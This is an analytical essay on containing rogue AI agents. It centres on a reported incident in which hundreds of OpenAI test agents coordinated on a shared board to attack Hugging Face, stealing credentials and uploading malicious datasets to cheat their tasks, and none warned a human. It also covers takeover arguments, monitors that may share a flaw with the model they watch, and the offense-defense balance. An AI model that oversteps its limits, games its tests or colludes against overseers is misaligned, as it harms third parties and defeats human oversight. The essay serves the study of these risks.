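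The proposal therefore suits a lasting AI system with stable goals much better than an agent whose character has shifted during a single run. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to pass a test, and the right to own property would have given them little reason to stop unless they wanted something after the test.

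## Would other AI systems stop a rogue one?

Other AI systems might catch an agent that goes rogue partway through a task, even though the threat of punishment would probably not deter it. If one instance in 10,000 misbehaves, the other 9,999 still do what their owners want. Those owners control far more money and computing power than the rogue agent. They could assign some of their instances to watch network traffic, screen payments and review code, at any hour and as fast as the rogue agent works.

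People make the same argument about much more capable systems. *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI* points out that the ability needed to take over the world rises with the general level of technology. Inventing a gun gives nobody much power if other people have guns too. A very intelligent AI would likewise struggle to overpower a world full of other very intelligent AIs with a stake in stopping it. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues that if the strongest AI could turn the world's forests and fields into factories and solar farms by 2030, the second-strongest could fit our buildings with protective sensors, lamps and air filters by then.

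### The strategy-stealing assumption

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made this idea more precise in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The name comes from game theory. In a game like tic-tac-toe, an extra move never hurts a player, so the second player can't have a strategy that guarantees a win. If the second player had one, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy as if playing second. Both players would be certain to win, which is impossible.

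Christiano applied the idea to competition between people and unaligned AI, meaning AI with goals that people don't share. He assumed that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, people with similar resources could use a matching one to gain about as much. Suppose unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and people control the rest. People could divide their resources into 99 equal parts and use each as the AI uses its own. On average, they would get about 99% of the influence, and they might do better by cooperating against the AI.

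Christiano also listed ways the assumption could fail. The most basic is that alignment may be hard. If developers can align only their weaker systems, people will have no AI capable of carrying out the strategy they want to copy. People are also physically fragile, so an AI could threaten to kill them, and they might have no equivalent threat to make. Finally, many people care more about the near future than about long-run influence. Christiano thought this might give unaligned AI a one-time advantage but would not change the basic competition.

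An AI system that defers to its owner will also defer to the owner's mistakes. In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff decided that a suspicious test didn't need to be stopped, and a monitoring system that deferred to them would have let it continue.

Even if the assumption is correct, it doesn't limit how much damage an agent can do. It concerns shares of long-run influence, and people could keep 99% of that influence while an agent with very few resources wiped a hospital's records. Copying the agent's strategy wouldn't help the hospital, because it gains nothing by wiping someone else's records. The hospital needs a defense that works, and the cost of that defense depends on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage.

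### What a rogue agent can do that its opponents can't

In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued that good AI would often fail to stop bad AI, however powerful the good AI was. He was writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can. He gave four reasons: attack may be easier than defense, people may not trust the good AGIs, the defenders' resources are limited, and a good defense may require preventing dangerous AGIs from being built at all.

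Lack of trust matters because defense requires access. A company won't let an AI system read all its messages or shut down its servers without good reason to trust it, but a rogue agent needs only a stolen password. In an earlier post, which Max Ra quoted in a comment, Byrnes listed other advantages of an out-of-control AGI. It could steal resources, lie to people and institutions, and cause blackouts or pandemics, and it wouldn't have to coordinate many human actors, as the defenders would.

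The law restricts defenders too. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* notes that a defensive AI acts for people or companies that must obey the law and would be liable if the AI broke it. The computer scientist Yann LeCun expects "good AI" to stop bad AI, but the law may not allow it to. If Hugging Face's security tools had traced the July attack to OpenAI's computers, breaking in to shut the agents down would probably have been a crime, so Hugging Face would have had to ask OpenAI to do it.

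Even when well-behaved AI systems vastly outnumber the rogue one, limited resources restrict how many can watch for it. Most of the 9,999 well-behaved instances are writing software or answering customers, and nobody has asked them to look for intruders. Their owners would have to pay for monitoring that finds nothing on most days. Stopping a rogue system therefore depends more on how many instances are monitoring, and what they can see, than on the total number of well-behaved instances.

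Byrnes doubted that better cybersecurity, global coordination or societal resilience would solve these problems. He thought only extreme options might work. Governments or others could forcibly prevent anyone from creating AGI, or build a massive defense system after an AGI had caused a catastrophe. Developers could also build friendly AGIs that aren't "corrigible", meaning they might not let people correct them or shut them down. Such an AGI could act without waiting for permission, but if its goals turned out to be wrong, people might be unable to stop it. Byrnes thought it unlikely that anyone would carry out these measures.

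His argument is weaker for present agents, because defenders can give software authority over their own systems in advance. PyPI's security software did not wait for a person's approval before removing the malicious package that an Anthropic model had published. Banks also let software block payments. Trust and law become much larger obstacles when stopping an agent requires acting on someone else's computers.

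In the Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, says he thinks a balance of power among AI systems is a reasonable reply to many horror stories about AI. But he argues that it wouldn't help if AI systems collectively had different goals from people and were willing to coordinate against them. The total number and resources of AI systems would then matter, and giving every company and government its own AI would strengthen the side opposed to people.

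Karnofsky estimates that whoever created the first human-level AI could use the computing power that trained it to run several hundred million copies for about a year. That many copies would equal about 5–10% of the world's working-age population. He also expects hostile AI systems to behave themselves most of the time while they wait for an opportunity, much as people planning a revolution avoid isolated, doomed attacks.

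Karnofsky's essay assumes that the AI systems would coordinate and leaves the reasons to later essays, so it doesn't show that other AI systems would side with a single rogue agent. If they sided with people, the balance of power would work as its supporters expect. The attack on Hugging Face offers some evidence of how other systems would respond, because hundreds of agents had the chance to oppose it, ignore it or join in.

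### How the agents recruited one another

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents for its ExploitGym tests and meant to keep them isolated from one another. METR investigated with the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, and found that about 1,200 of the agents ended up on a shared message board. About 700 took part in the attack.

The board began on July 8, when an agent that later called itself PHASEONE10841 concluded that it could not solve its task in the intended way. It had noticed that it could create folders in a software store that many agents used, and that other agents could read the folders' names, so it put a request for ideas in one. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. One of them wrote in its reasoning, "We've found other agents!"

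A second agent with the same task and a much larger budget appeared the next morning. PHASEONE10841 gave it a file of findings, and the second agent began assigning work to others. While active, it sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board. METR traced the work of 30 randomly chosen agents and found that nine had received assignments from the second agent, either directly or through other agents.

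Some agents sought out others that had little budget left and persuaded them to try experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks but give the rest useful information. One agent agreed, reasoning that "We should obey collective", but then tried to put off its experiment for two hours. Another told it to keep its promise because the result would "save hundreds", and the reluctant agent apparently went ahead.

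Agents needed much less pressure to join the attack itself. Early on July 11, an agent showed that it could read files on a Hugging Face server, and another agent reproduced the method and shared it. Until then, about 20% of the agents on the board had been taking part. Hundreds more switched from other projects, and over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board in this period joined quickly.

METR used AI tools to identify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Most agents had several.

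| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Getting information about the test's scoring program, or access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| Following another agent's assignment or a division of labor | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to attack | 25 |
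| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators did not check these labels in detail, so small differences mean little. But if the labels are roughly right, about three quarters of the agents joined without an assignment. They saw many other agents using a method that worked, and they joined to look for something useful. This is more worrying for containment than a chain of command would be, because removing the coordinators would not necessarily have stopped others from joining.

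The agents generally knew that the attack was outside their task. One recognized that attacking outside infrastructure was out of scope but continued, reasoning "task impossible, peers doing it". The balance-of-power argument treats other agents as a safeguard, but this agent took their participation as a reason to continue.

### No agent warned a human

A few agents did hold back. One recognized that another agent had probably uploaded malicious datasets, and decided to stay away. Another had obtained a key that could reboot or delete Hugging Face's servers. It decided not to do either because of the ethical risks, although it kept using other stolen credentials.

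In one case, an agent restrained another. An agent with access to somebody's email account considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It asked the board for consent, and another agent vetoed the email as social engineering, which means manipulating a person to get access. The first agent obeyed. But the agent that issued the veto had also found the stolen Hugging Face credentials and developed the first successful malicious dataset. Oddly, it objected to social engineering but not to those actions, so its objection did not protect Hugging Face.

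METR searched all the records it had for agents that tried to warn a person about what the others were doing. It found three to six that considered doing so, and none that did. According to METR's AI tools, some thought reporting was not their task, and others saw no way to do it. "We can notify? No user," one reasoned. These agents didn't look for another route. Some posted their concerns on the message board instead, including one that called for urgent containment after seeing a private key.

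None of the 1,200 agents warned anyone. If each had had an independent 1% chance of doing so, the probability that none did would have been about six in a million. Each agent's chance was therefore probably far below 1%, or something they had in common kept them all quiet. Adding more agents of the same kind would have done little to make a warning more likely.

Developers could give agents a simple way to report problems and train them to use it. By the same calculation, if each agent then had an independent 1% chance of speaking up, at least one in a group this large would almost certainly give a warning. A person would still have to understand the warning and act on it.

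### Would deployed agents behave the same way?

These agents were unusual in several ways. About 95% were instances of the research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. Many had tasks that nobody could complete as intended. ExploitGym estimates that this is true of roughly 30–40% of the targets. A general way to cheat would have helped all of these agents, so they gave up little by cooperating. A researcher noted that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. METR did not investigate whether this training explained why they were willing to take orders from strangers.

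The 90% figure also comes from a selected group. The agents on the board had mostly found it while looking for ways to cheat, and they chose to use it. They were a small minority of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched. The figure is good evidence of how fast an attack can spread among agents that are already cooperating, but a poor estimate of how many agents in general would join one.

Customers' agents have fewer reasons to cooperate with a rogue agent. An agent that handles refunds for an airline gains nothing from helping another agent break into a bank, and it usually has a user or employer it can report the request to. It may never encounter the rogue agent at all. Mass recruitment should therefore be less likely among customers' agents than in OpenAI's tests.

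A shared aim does not fully explain why the agents helped each other, though. They had many different tasks, and some gave up their own chance of success to help others. Many freely shared discoveries that did not help with their own tasks, and METR saw little sign of free-riding. If this inclination to help comes from training rather than from the test, it could also appear in agents that companies let exchange messages, whatever work they do.

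### The AI systems that helped the defenders

Other AI systems helped Hugging Face detect the intrusion and then reconstruct it within hours. The company's analysis agents also worked out which credentials the intruder had touched and separated real damage from decoy activity. Unlike the agents on the message board, they were assigned to find an intruder and had nothing to gain from the attack.

This is the best evidence from the incident that AI can help stop a rogue agent, but the help came late. The agents had been inside the production systems for about two days when Hugging Face cut them off. AI saved time in analyzing the attack, but it isn't known to have saved as much time in ending it.

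Hugging Face first tried to analyze the attack with leading models from commercial providers, but the providers' safeguards blocked its requests. Such an analysis requires giving a model large amounts of malicious code and the attacker's commands, and the safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing-based company Zhipu AI that anyone can download and run on their own computers. Running it in-house also kept the attack data, and the credentials in it, on Hugging Face's systems.

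The attackers faced no such obstacle. GPT-5.6 Sol normally has protections against hacking requests, but OpenAI had turned off its cybersecurity classifiers, which detect such requests, for the tests. This is a small, practical version of the trust problem that Byrnes described, because Hugging Face had to show that it was acting in good faith to get past the providers' software, and the agents attacking it did not.

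Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, called this an "asymmetric disadvantage" for defenders, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026). He expects the gap to widen as unrestricted open models improve. Hugging Face's Delangue wrote that all defenders need more powerful models "without restrictions". His company was more moderate in its own disclosure, saying that the episode was not an argument against safeguards on commercial models and advising defenders to have their own model tested and ready before an attack.

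The refusals do help keep criminals from misusing the models. Attackers in other recent cases had tricked models into helping by presenting the work as legitimate defense, so a provider that believed everyone who claimed to be a victim would also help some criminals. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment firm Robert W. Baird, told AsiaOne that AI companies should control who gets which capabilities instead of refusing everybody or removing the safeguards. This seems the most sensible answer, provided defenders can get approval before they need it.

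### Access for defenders since the attack

OpenAI already had such a program. Its cybersecurity project, Daybreak, launched in June 2026 and included a system for giving approved organizations access to more permissive models, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. OpenAI announced on July 21 that it had brought Hugging Face into its trusted access program, more than a week after Hugging Face had ended the intrusion.

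In August, OpenAI added two levels of access to its Daybreak cybersecurity program. Daybreak Blue offers general models with safeguards adjusted for defensive work, such as incident response and malware analysis. Daybreak Red adds GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model trained for security research. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% of the advanced cybersecurity requests in OpenAI's internal test, while the standard GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% (also reported in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak Cybersecurity Programme, Launches More Permissive GPT-5.6-Cyber Model*).

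Daybreak Blue, the level OpenAI recommends as a starting point for most defenders, raised Sol's rate only to 2%. But the test covered work such as finding vulnerabilities, which is more sensitive than reading the records of an attack, so it doesn't establish how often Blue would refuse a company in Hugging Face's position. An organization that relies on Blue should try it on old attack data before an emergency.

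OpenAI has since put more money and newer models into the effort. In September it offered defenders $1 billion in AI credits (Fadilpašić, 2026, *OpenAI puts its money where its mouth is*). OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October, describes a "defender's window", a limited time to strengthen protections before advanced hacking abilities become widely available. In November, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced a successor model trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. That training matters because a permissive model that went rogue would be a dangerous attacker.

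Access still depends on approval. OpenAI checks applicants' identities, monitors their use and requires legal assurances. A large technology company can get approved in advance, but a small hospital or a volunteer software project may not think to apply until an attack has begun. Approved security companies can now build the models into products for their own clients, which could protect organizations that never apply, provided they bought the product before the attack.

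### Copies of one model make poor guards

Defenders that get past the refusals still have to choose which model to use as a guard. A copy of the rogue agent would share any flaw in its weights. Text that made the agent go rogue may also affect any guard that has to read it. Both would be common-cause failures, in which a single cause makes both the agent and the guard fail.

METR's investigators had to take this risk because they could not read thousands of pages of records in six days. They gave most of the analysis to instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They found that Sol often accepted the point of view of the agent whose records it was reading, and they worried that its summaries made the agents' reasoning look better, or their coordination more impressive, than it was. They noticed no specific lies but could not rule them out, partly because reading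 about agents that worked together in secret might encourage Sol to do the same.

A copy of the agent can still be useful if the agent's persona shift comes from its context. A copy with a fresh context may remain well behaved, especially if its only task is to review the agent's actions. OpenAI found that a second model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions it checked, which supports using reviewers. A copy is much less useful if the problem is in the weights, or if it can exchange messages freely with the agent.

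A model from another developer has different weights and usually different training, so it is less likely to have the same hidden flaw. A different name doesn't ensure this, since the research model and GPT-5.6 Sol, which both joined the attack, both came from OpenAI. Separate companies may also train their models on much of the same internet text, which could give the models similar blind spots. Hugging Face found another shared weakness when safeguards on all the commercial models it tried blocked the same work. GLM-5.2 helped because the team could run it without a provider's permission.

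The number of different models is also small. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that one to five companies might each run a million copies of their one to three smartest AIs. That would amount to "basically 10 minds" deciding almost everything. Millions of copies could watch far more computers than ten people could, but they might have only about ten ways of judging what they saw.

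Defenders may not know which model is attacking them. Hugging Face did not know what was driving the attack until OpenAI came forward. A defender in that position can't make sure to pick a different model as its guard, but it can run guards from two developers so that at least one is not a copy of the attacker.

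## Does attack or defense have the advantage?

Defenders with trustworthy AI can still lose if attacks cost much less than the defenses against them. The offense-defense balance is how much a defender must spend to offset a given amount of spending by an attacker. If a company must spend $3 million on security to offset $1 million spent on hacking, the balance favors attackers. The containment argument assumes that each step of an attack faces a check that usually works, and a large advantage for attackers would make that assumption false.

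The idea of an offense-defense balance comes from the study of war. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, compared what an attacker must spend on forces to take territory with what the defender has spent on its forces. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, extended the idea to cyberattacks and pointed out that the ratio can change as both sides spend more. For example, a wall along half a border gives much less than half the protection of a complete one, because the attacker can walk around it. In 1940 Germany invaded France by going around the Maginot Line, which France had not extended along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost.

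### What happens when both sides try harder

Garfinkel and Dafoe built a simple model of the search for software flaws. A program contains N flaws, and attackers and defenders each look for them at random. Attackers can use any flaw they find that the defenders have missed, which security researchers call a zero day. If attackers find A flaws and defenders find D, then on average:

Flaws attackers can use = A × (N − D) / N

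Suppose that a program has 100 flaws and that the two sides always find equal numbers.

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws attackers can use, on average |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 25 | 19 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 75 | 19 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

When attackers and defenders both get better at searching software for flaws, attackers benefit at first, because the two sides rarely find the same ones. Once each side finds more than half of the flaws, further searching helps defenders, because fewer and fewer flaws remain open. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. By their reasoning, AI that finds flaws automatically could make software less safe for a while and much safer later.

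Defenders could take a long time to gain the advantage, because an attacker may need only one flaw. Suppose a system has 100 flaws and each side searches independently. If each side finds 90, the attackers will have about nine that the defenders missed. Even if each side finds 99, there is a 99% chance that the attackers have found the one the defenders missed.

A lone rogue agent would probably find far fewer flaws than the defenders. If it found five while they found 90, it would have a 42% chance of having at least one it could use. If they found 99, its chance would fall to 5%. The defenders in this model are everyone with an interest in fixing the software, who together put a great deal of effort into a widely used program but may put almost none into a scheduling system that one hospital wrote for itself.

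The model assumes that nobody adds new flaws and that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. If both sides tend to find the same flaws, defenders do better. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought that highly optimized tools might have this effect. The security researcher Eric Rescorla had argued that attackers seldom rediscover the flaws defenders find, so searching for flaws does little for defense. The model gives the same result when effort is low, since defenders who find 10 flaws out of 100 leave attackers with 90% of their discoveries. It also assumes that a flaw is closed as soon as a defender finds it, which turned out to be badly wrong in 2026.

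### Why the balance differs by domain

Defenders eventually gain the advantage in this model because the number of flaws is finite and defenders can close each one completely. Other kinds of attack may lack one of these features. Interceptors, for example, sometimes miss incoming missiles. If each interceptor works 80% of the time and a ship fires one at each missile, two missiles out of 10 get through, and 20 out of 100. More spending on both sides keeps helping the attacker unless the ship can launch enough interceptors to leave no gaps around it, and interceptors packed that closely would probably get in one another's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe are far from certain, but they think drones might manage this better because drones can hover and coordinate.

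Deceiving people is probably closer to the missile case. Training makes employees less likely to fall for a false message but can't eliminate the risk, and an agent can keep sending messages. A payment limit protects a bank better because it applies to every payment, however persuasive the request.

*Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (Corsi, Kilian and Mallah, 2024) argues that the same AI system can favor attackers in one domain and defenders in another. The paper expects attackers to have the easier job in many cases, because exploiting an existing weakness takes less planning and coordination than protecting everything. This is a reasonable starting assumption, but the paper presents it as a general tendency and does not measure it.

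### What each side has in its favor

An attacker can try many openings and needs only one to work. If a company has 50 possible ways in and an agent has a 2% chance with each, it has a 64% chance of getting in somewhere. An attacker can also choose when to strike, as the Bangladesh Bank thieves did. It doesn't have to care what it breaks, while a defender's repair has to leave the system working for everyone who depends on it. Law and lack of trust also keep defenders off other people's computers.

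After the break-in, the odds start to favor the defender. Suppose the agent needs six more steps to do serious harm and has a 20% chance of being caught and stopped at each. It would complete all six only 26% of the time, which lowers its overall chance of success from 64% to about 17%. Needing fewer steps helps the agent as much as being more skilled, which is why a single password that opens several systems is so dangerous.

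The defender also owns the system, so its staff can read the code, attack it themselves before release, and place alarms where an intruder won't expect them. They can disconnect a server they no longer trust and rebuild it from a clean copy. A software developer can protect millions of users by writing one fix, while an attacker often has to adapt an attack to each kind of target. But a defender without the time or money may not do these things.

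### More flaws found than fixed

Researchers had recorded more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. The security company VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Attackers are known to have exploited about 1.4% of the flaws, roughly the same share as before.

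The steady percentage implies about 1,400 exploited flaws. If the total number of flaws more than doubled while the share exploited stayed the same, the number exploited also more than doubled. Still, AI did not turn every new discovery into an attack, and some flaws are too obscure or awkward to be worth using.

A count of attacks is also a poor measure of the balance between attack and defense. Tabarrok argued that the balance in war rarely changes, using a graph of conflict deaths as part of his evidence. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* replies that deaths in conflict do not measure the balance. Counts of software attacks have a similar problem, because attackers may leave an easy target alone if they have nothing to gain from it. A rogue agent might want different things from the criminals and spies whose attacks are counted today.

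The best-known attempt to give defenders a head start is Project Glasswing. In April 2026 Anthropic decided that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at hacking for general release, and gave it to selected organizations so they could secure their software. The head start lasted only until June, when the company released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

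Glasswing found flaws much faster than people repaired them. VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public ledger and counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers (Infosecurity Magazine, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, 2026). The fixed ones were about 4% of the total. Some repairs may be missing from the ledger, and maintainers had had little time to act on the newest reports. Even so, the gap is large enough that the number of discoveries is a poor measure of how much safer the software has become.

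Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found that the ability to exploit flaws had jumped to about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. Both sides benefit from finding flaws, while exploiting them mainly helps attackers, although a working exploit also helps defenders prove that a flaw is urgent. If AI improves exploitation faster than discovery and repair, attackers will gain more from each new AI model than one would expect from Garfinkel and Dafoe's model.

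### PHP2Shell, a race between repair and attack

In October 2026, defenders had to repair a large part of the web at once. By some estimates, more than 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. Two flaws in PHP, nicknamed PHP2Shell, could let a stranger run commands on a server without logging in. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) describes how one of them worked. A request that used up its allowed memory at a particular instant could interrupt PHP while it was setting up some data. PHP could later use the unfinished data as if it were complete, which corrupted PHP's memory.

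The defenders had known about one of the flaws since an outside audit pointed to it in 2024, according to Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*. At the time nobody knew how to use it to take over a server, and each possible repair threatened to break other software or slow it down. Few developers understood that part of the code, and they had other work. The repair stalled and restarted for months.

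Researchers ran AI code-review tools on PHP in 2026, and on August 11 someone at the security company Calif reported what the flaws could do. The report made fixing them the security team's most urgent job, but users did not get the fix until October 21, 71 days later.

OpenAI and two security companies, Wiz and Trail of Bits, found the same flaws in their own audits. This is some evidence that AI tools lead different searchers to the same flaws, as Garfinkel and Dafoe thought they might. In their model, this overlap helps defenders because they have already fixed any flaw that both sides find. But it helps only if defenders can make repairs quickly. PHP's flaws stayed open for 71 days after the report, and an attacker with similar tools could have found them too.

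People were the bottleneck. A week before the release, *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) described the team as a small group of volunteers and paid contractors with limited time. A member reads every report and tries to reproduce the problem before reaching a verdict. This is sensible because a wrong repair could break websites around the world, but AI can produce reports much faster than such a team can check them.

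The plan was to keep the flaws secret until everyone could install the repair on the same day. Rumors began to spread on social media on October 19, and Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack working. The details leaked a day before the scheduled disclosure (Poireault, 2026, *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*), and the PHP Foundation brought the release forward by a day. Early on October 21, before the official release, the software supplier Chainguard published files containing the repair, which it had received in advance. Attackers could then use the repair to identify the flaws while most PHP users were still waiting for it.

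*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempted attacks to October 17, two days before the rumors, so someone may already have known about the flaw. Far more attackers joined in soon after the patch came out.

Defenders have the advantage of being able to shut down systems they own. On October 21, companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline, which was disruptive but worked at once and did not require anyone to understand the flaw. Repair was much slower. A VirusTotal analysis, reported by Greig, found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP. Only 85,000 of them, under 2%, had been running the latest versions available before the emergency. At least 758,000 were running versions so old that PHP's developers no longer repair them. The security group Cisco Talos estimated that roughly half of the vulnerable systems might never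 receive the fix.

In the model with 100 flaws, attackers can do nothing once defenders have found them all. But if half the world's computers never install the patches, attackers can use any of the 100 flaws on those machines, and they can learn where to look from the published patches. Better searching for flaws can then make those machines less safe.

### Why the attacks did so little at first

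Two days after the release, criminals who run Mirai, a network of hijacked devices, had begun trying to exploit the flaws. VulnCheck had also found a way past a common protection that shuffles where a program's data sits in memory, but nobody had confirmed a successful break-in (Kovacs, 2026, *Mirai Botnet Operators Join PHP2Shell Attacks as ASLR Bypass Exploits Emerge*). By October 26, attacks had worked against a researcher's decoy servers, but there were still no reports of mass exploitation (SC Media UK, *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*).

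The security company GreyNoise runs decoy servers that record attacks. Its *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) reports 209,276 attempts from 414 internet addresses by October 28. Two had succeeded, both from the same attacker.

Fast repairs do not explain that result, because the company had left some of its decoys vulnerable on purpose. Many of the attacks may have hit decoys that were not vulnerable, but most were probably not good enough. Dozens of experts had said that an attacker would usually have to tailor the attack to a specific target. In the first week, the difficulty of tailoring attacks seems to have protected the web at least as much as the emergency response did.

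One attacker had already done that work. *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) describes an investigation in which the security company Dream found 24 compromised firewalls, devices meant to keep intruders out of a network. Most of the attacks took place on October 23 and 24, so the campaign was under way while security companies were still reporting no confirmed break-ins. A lack of reported damage in the first days of an attack is therefore weak evidence that defenders are winning.

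The attacker, which Dream believes is Chinese, used a search engine for internet devices to find about 19,000 firewalls. It narrowed these by version and country to 240 targets and broke into 24 of them. It had built its own version of the attack for this make of firewall, which Jones (2026) identifies as Palo Alto Networks' in *Palo Alto Networks firewalls compromised in chained attacks using PHP2Shell*. PHP2Shell alone did not give it full control, so it also exploited a flaw in Linux. On 22 of the firewalls, it only left a way to return later. It concentrated on the other two, which appeared to belong to an organization affiliated with the US government.

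Dream found traces of several AI tools, including Anthropic's Claude Code and the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi. The traces do not establish how much of the work AI did, and people were presumably directing it. But the campaign fairly illustrates what an expert-level rogue agent might do. Few targets are worth the effort if skilled people need days to tailor each attack, but an agent that could do it in an hour could attack many more.

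*PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that by November 19, PHP had patched seven more critical flaws, one of them left by an incomplete fix for PHP2Shell. In December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the field had faced a real emergency or overreacted. Although the known damage was small for a flaw in so much of the web, nobody could be sure on October 21 that the attack would be so hard to adapt, and it is reasonable to close a website for a day to avoid a break-in that might last for months. The episode supports the emergency response, but it doesn't show that defenders can usually repair software faster than attackers can exploit it.

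### Can a win in one domain defeat every defense?

Some writers on AI takeover argue that strong defenses in most domains are not enough. Defenders often rely on several imperfect layers, each stopping some attacks that the others miss. But if an AI could take over by winning in a single domain, such as hacking, persuasion or weapons, defenses in the other domains would not stop it.

Suppose there are five such domains, and the defense holds 99% of the time in four of them but only 80% in the fifth. If the results are independent, all five defenses hold 77% of the time. Raising the four strong defenses to 99.9% brings that to 80%, while raising the weak one to 90% brings it to 86%. The argument is therefore a good reason to spend money on the weakest domain first.

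The argument's logic is hard to fault, because it assumes a domain in which victory is enough for takeover, but it doesn't show that such a domain exists for a particular attacker. In one example, an AI escapes from its developer, persuades a person to copy it to a computer connected to a weapon of mass destruction, fires the weapon and threatens to do it again. The example is meant to illustrate a short route to power, but the AI would have to succeed at hacking, persuasion and controlling a weapon, and a failure at any of these would stop it.

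A successful attack by an agent with limited resources also defeats only some of the defenders in a domain. The agents that gained administrative access at Hugging Face had beaten only one company's security. *China-Linked Hackers Suspected in AI-Assisted Breaches of Federal Agencies* (Bosch, 2026) reports that US officials believe hackers used an AI framework called ARTEX in recent intrusions involving systems at the CIA, the FBI and the Department of Agriculture. Those are serious defeats for some of the best-protected organizations in the world, but they did not give anyone control of the government. Spies usually want secrets rather than destruction, so the intrusions do not show how much damage the same access could have done.

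The single-domain argument applies to a lone agent when three things are true. Its first success must give it what it needs for the next, such as an administrator's password. The defenses in other domains must depend on the defense it has already beaten. And it must either finish before anyone cuts off its access or start something that continues without that access, such as the spread of a pathogen.

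Shared dependence is the most worrying of these conditions for ordinary defenses, because a flaw like PHP2Shell could let an attacker into banks, hospitals and power companies at once. Offline backups and separately enforced payment limits should still work.

An agent with no realistic way to take over could still do serious damage by succeeding in one domain against one badly defended target. The argument therefore matters for estimating the most damage an agent could do, even where it fails for takeover.

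## What if the harmful action cannot be undone?

Most societal defenses act only after an agent has done something wrong. A bank notices a strange payment and freezes the account, or a security team finds an intruder and cuts it off. This works when serious harm takes many steps, because defenders can notice the early steps and stop the later ones. If a single step does all the damage, or starts something that spreads without the agent's help, stopping the agent afterward does not prevent the harm.

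Irreversible harm can still have a limit. In the earlier hypothetical case of diverted supplier payments, stopping the agent after 15 hours instead of 30 would have halved the damage even if the bank had recovered nothing. An agent that destroys a company's only photo archive does permanent harm, but only to the archive.

Harm that sustains itself is a bigger problem for the damage model, which assumes that harm ends when the agent is stopped. The model needs another term:

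Damage = (rate of harm × containment time) + harm that continues afterward − losses restored

Suppose an agent causes an infection to reach ten people, and somebody shuts the agent down within the hour. If the number of new infections doubles every week, 630 people will have caught the disease after five weeks and 20,470 after ten. Shutting down the agent doesn't change either number. If 1% of those infected die, the infections in those ten weeks will cause about 205 deaths, which cannot be undone. Real epidemics slow down as people become immune or avoid one another, but then the size of the population and the public health response limit the harm, rather than the agent's small budget or short life.

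### What defenders can recover

Only a barrier that comes before the action can limit irreversible harm. The table lists the last barrier for five kinds of harm.

| Harm | What defenders can recover | Last barrier before the action | Does it rely on a person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting data that has a backup | Almost everything, after some downtime | Limits on the agent's access, including to the backup | No |
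| Publishing secrets | A new password can replace a stolen one, but nobody can recall a medical record | Limits on what the agent can read and send | Usually not |
| Causing deaths | Nothing for the victims | A dose limit in a medical device, or a nurse who questions an order | Often |
| Releasing a pathogen | Vaccines and quarantine may slow the spread | Screening of DNA orders, then a laboratory's staff and physical controls | Mostly |
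| Escalating a military crisis | Diplomacy may end the fighting but can't undo it | A commander's decision to fire | Yes, unless the weapon is autonomous |

Which of these rows an action belongs in can depend on what the agent can reach. The coding agent that wiped PocketOS's data also deleted the backups, which made a normally repairable mistake much harder to repair. Repairable harm can also lead to permanent harm as it spreads. Engineers could restore power after the 2025 Iberian blackout, but nobody could undo the deaths that resulted from it.

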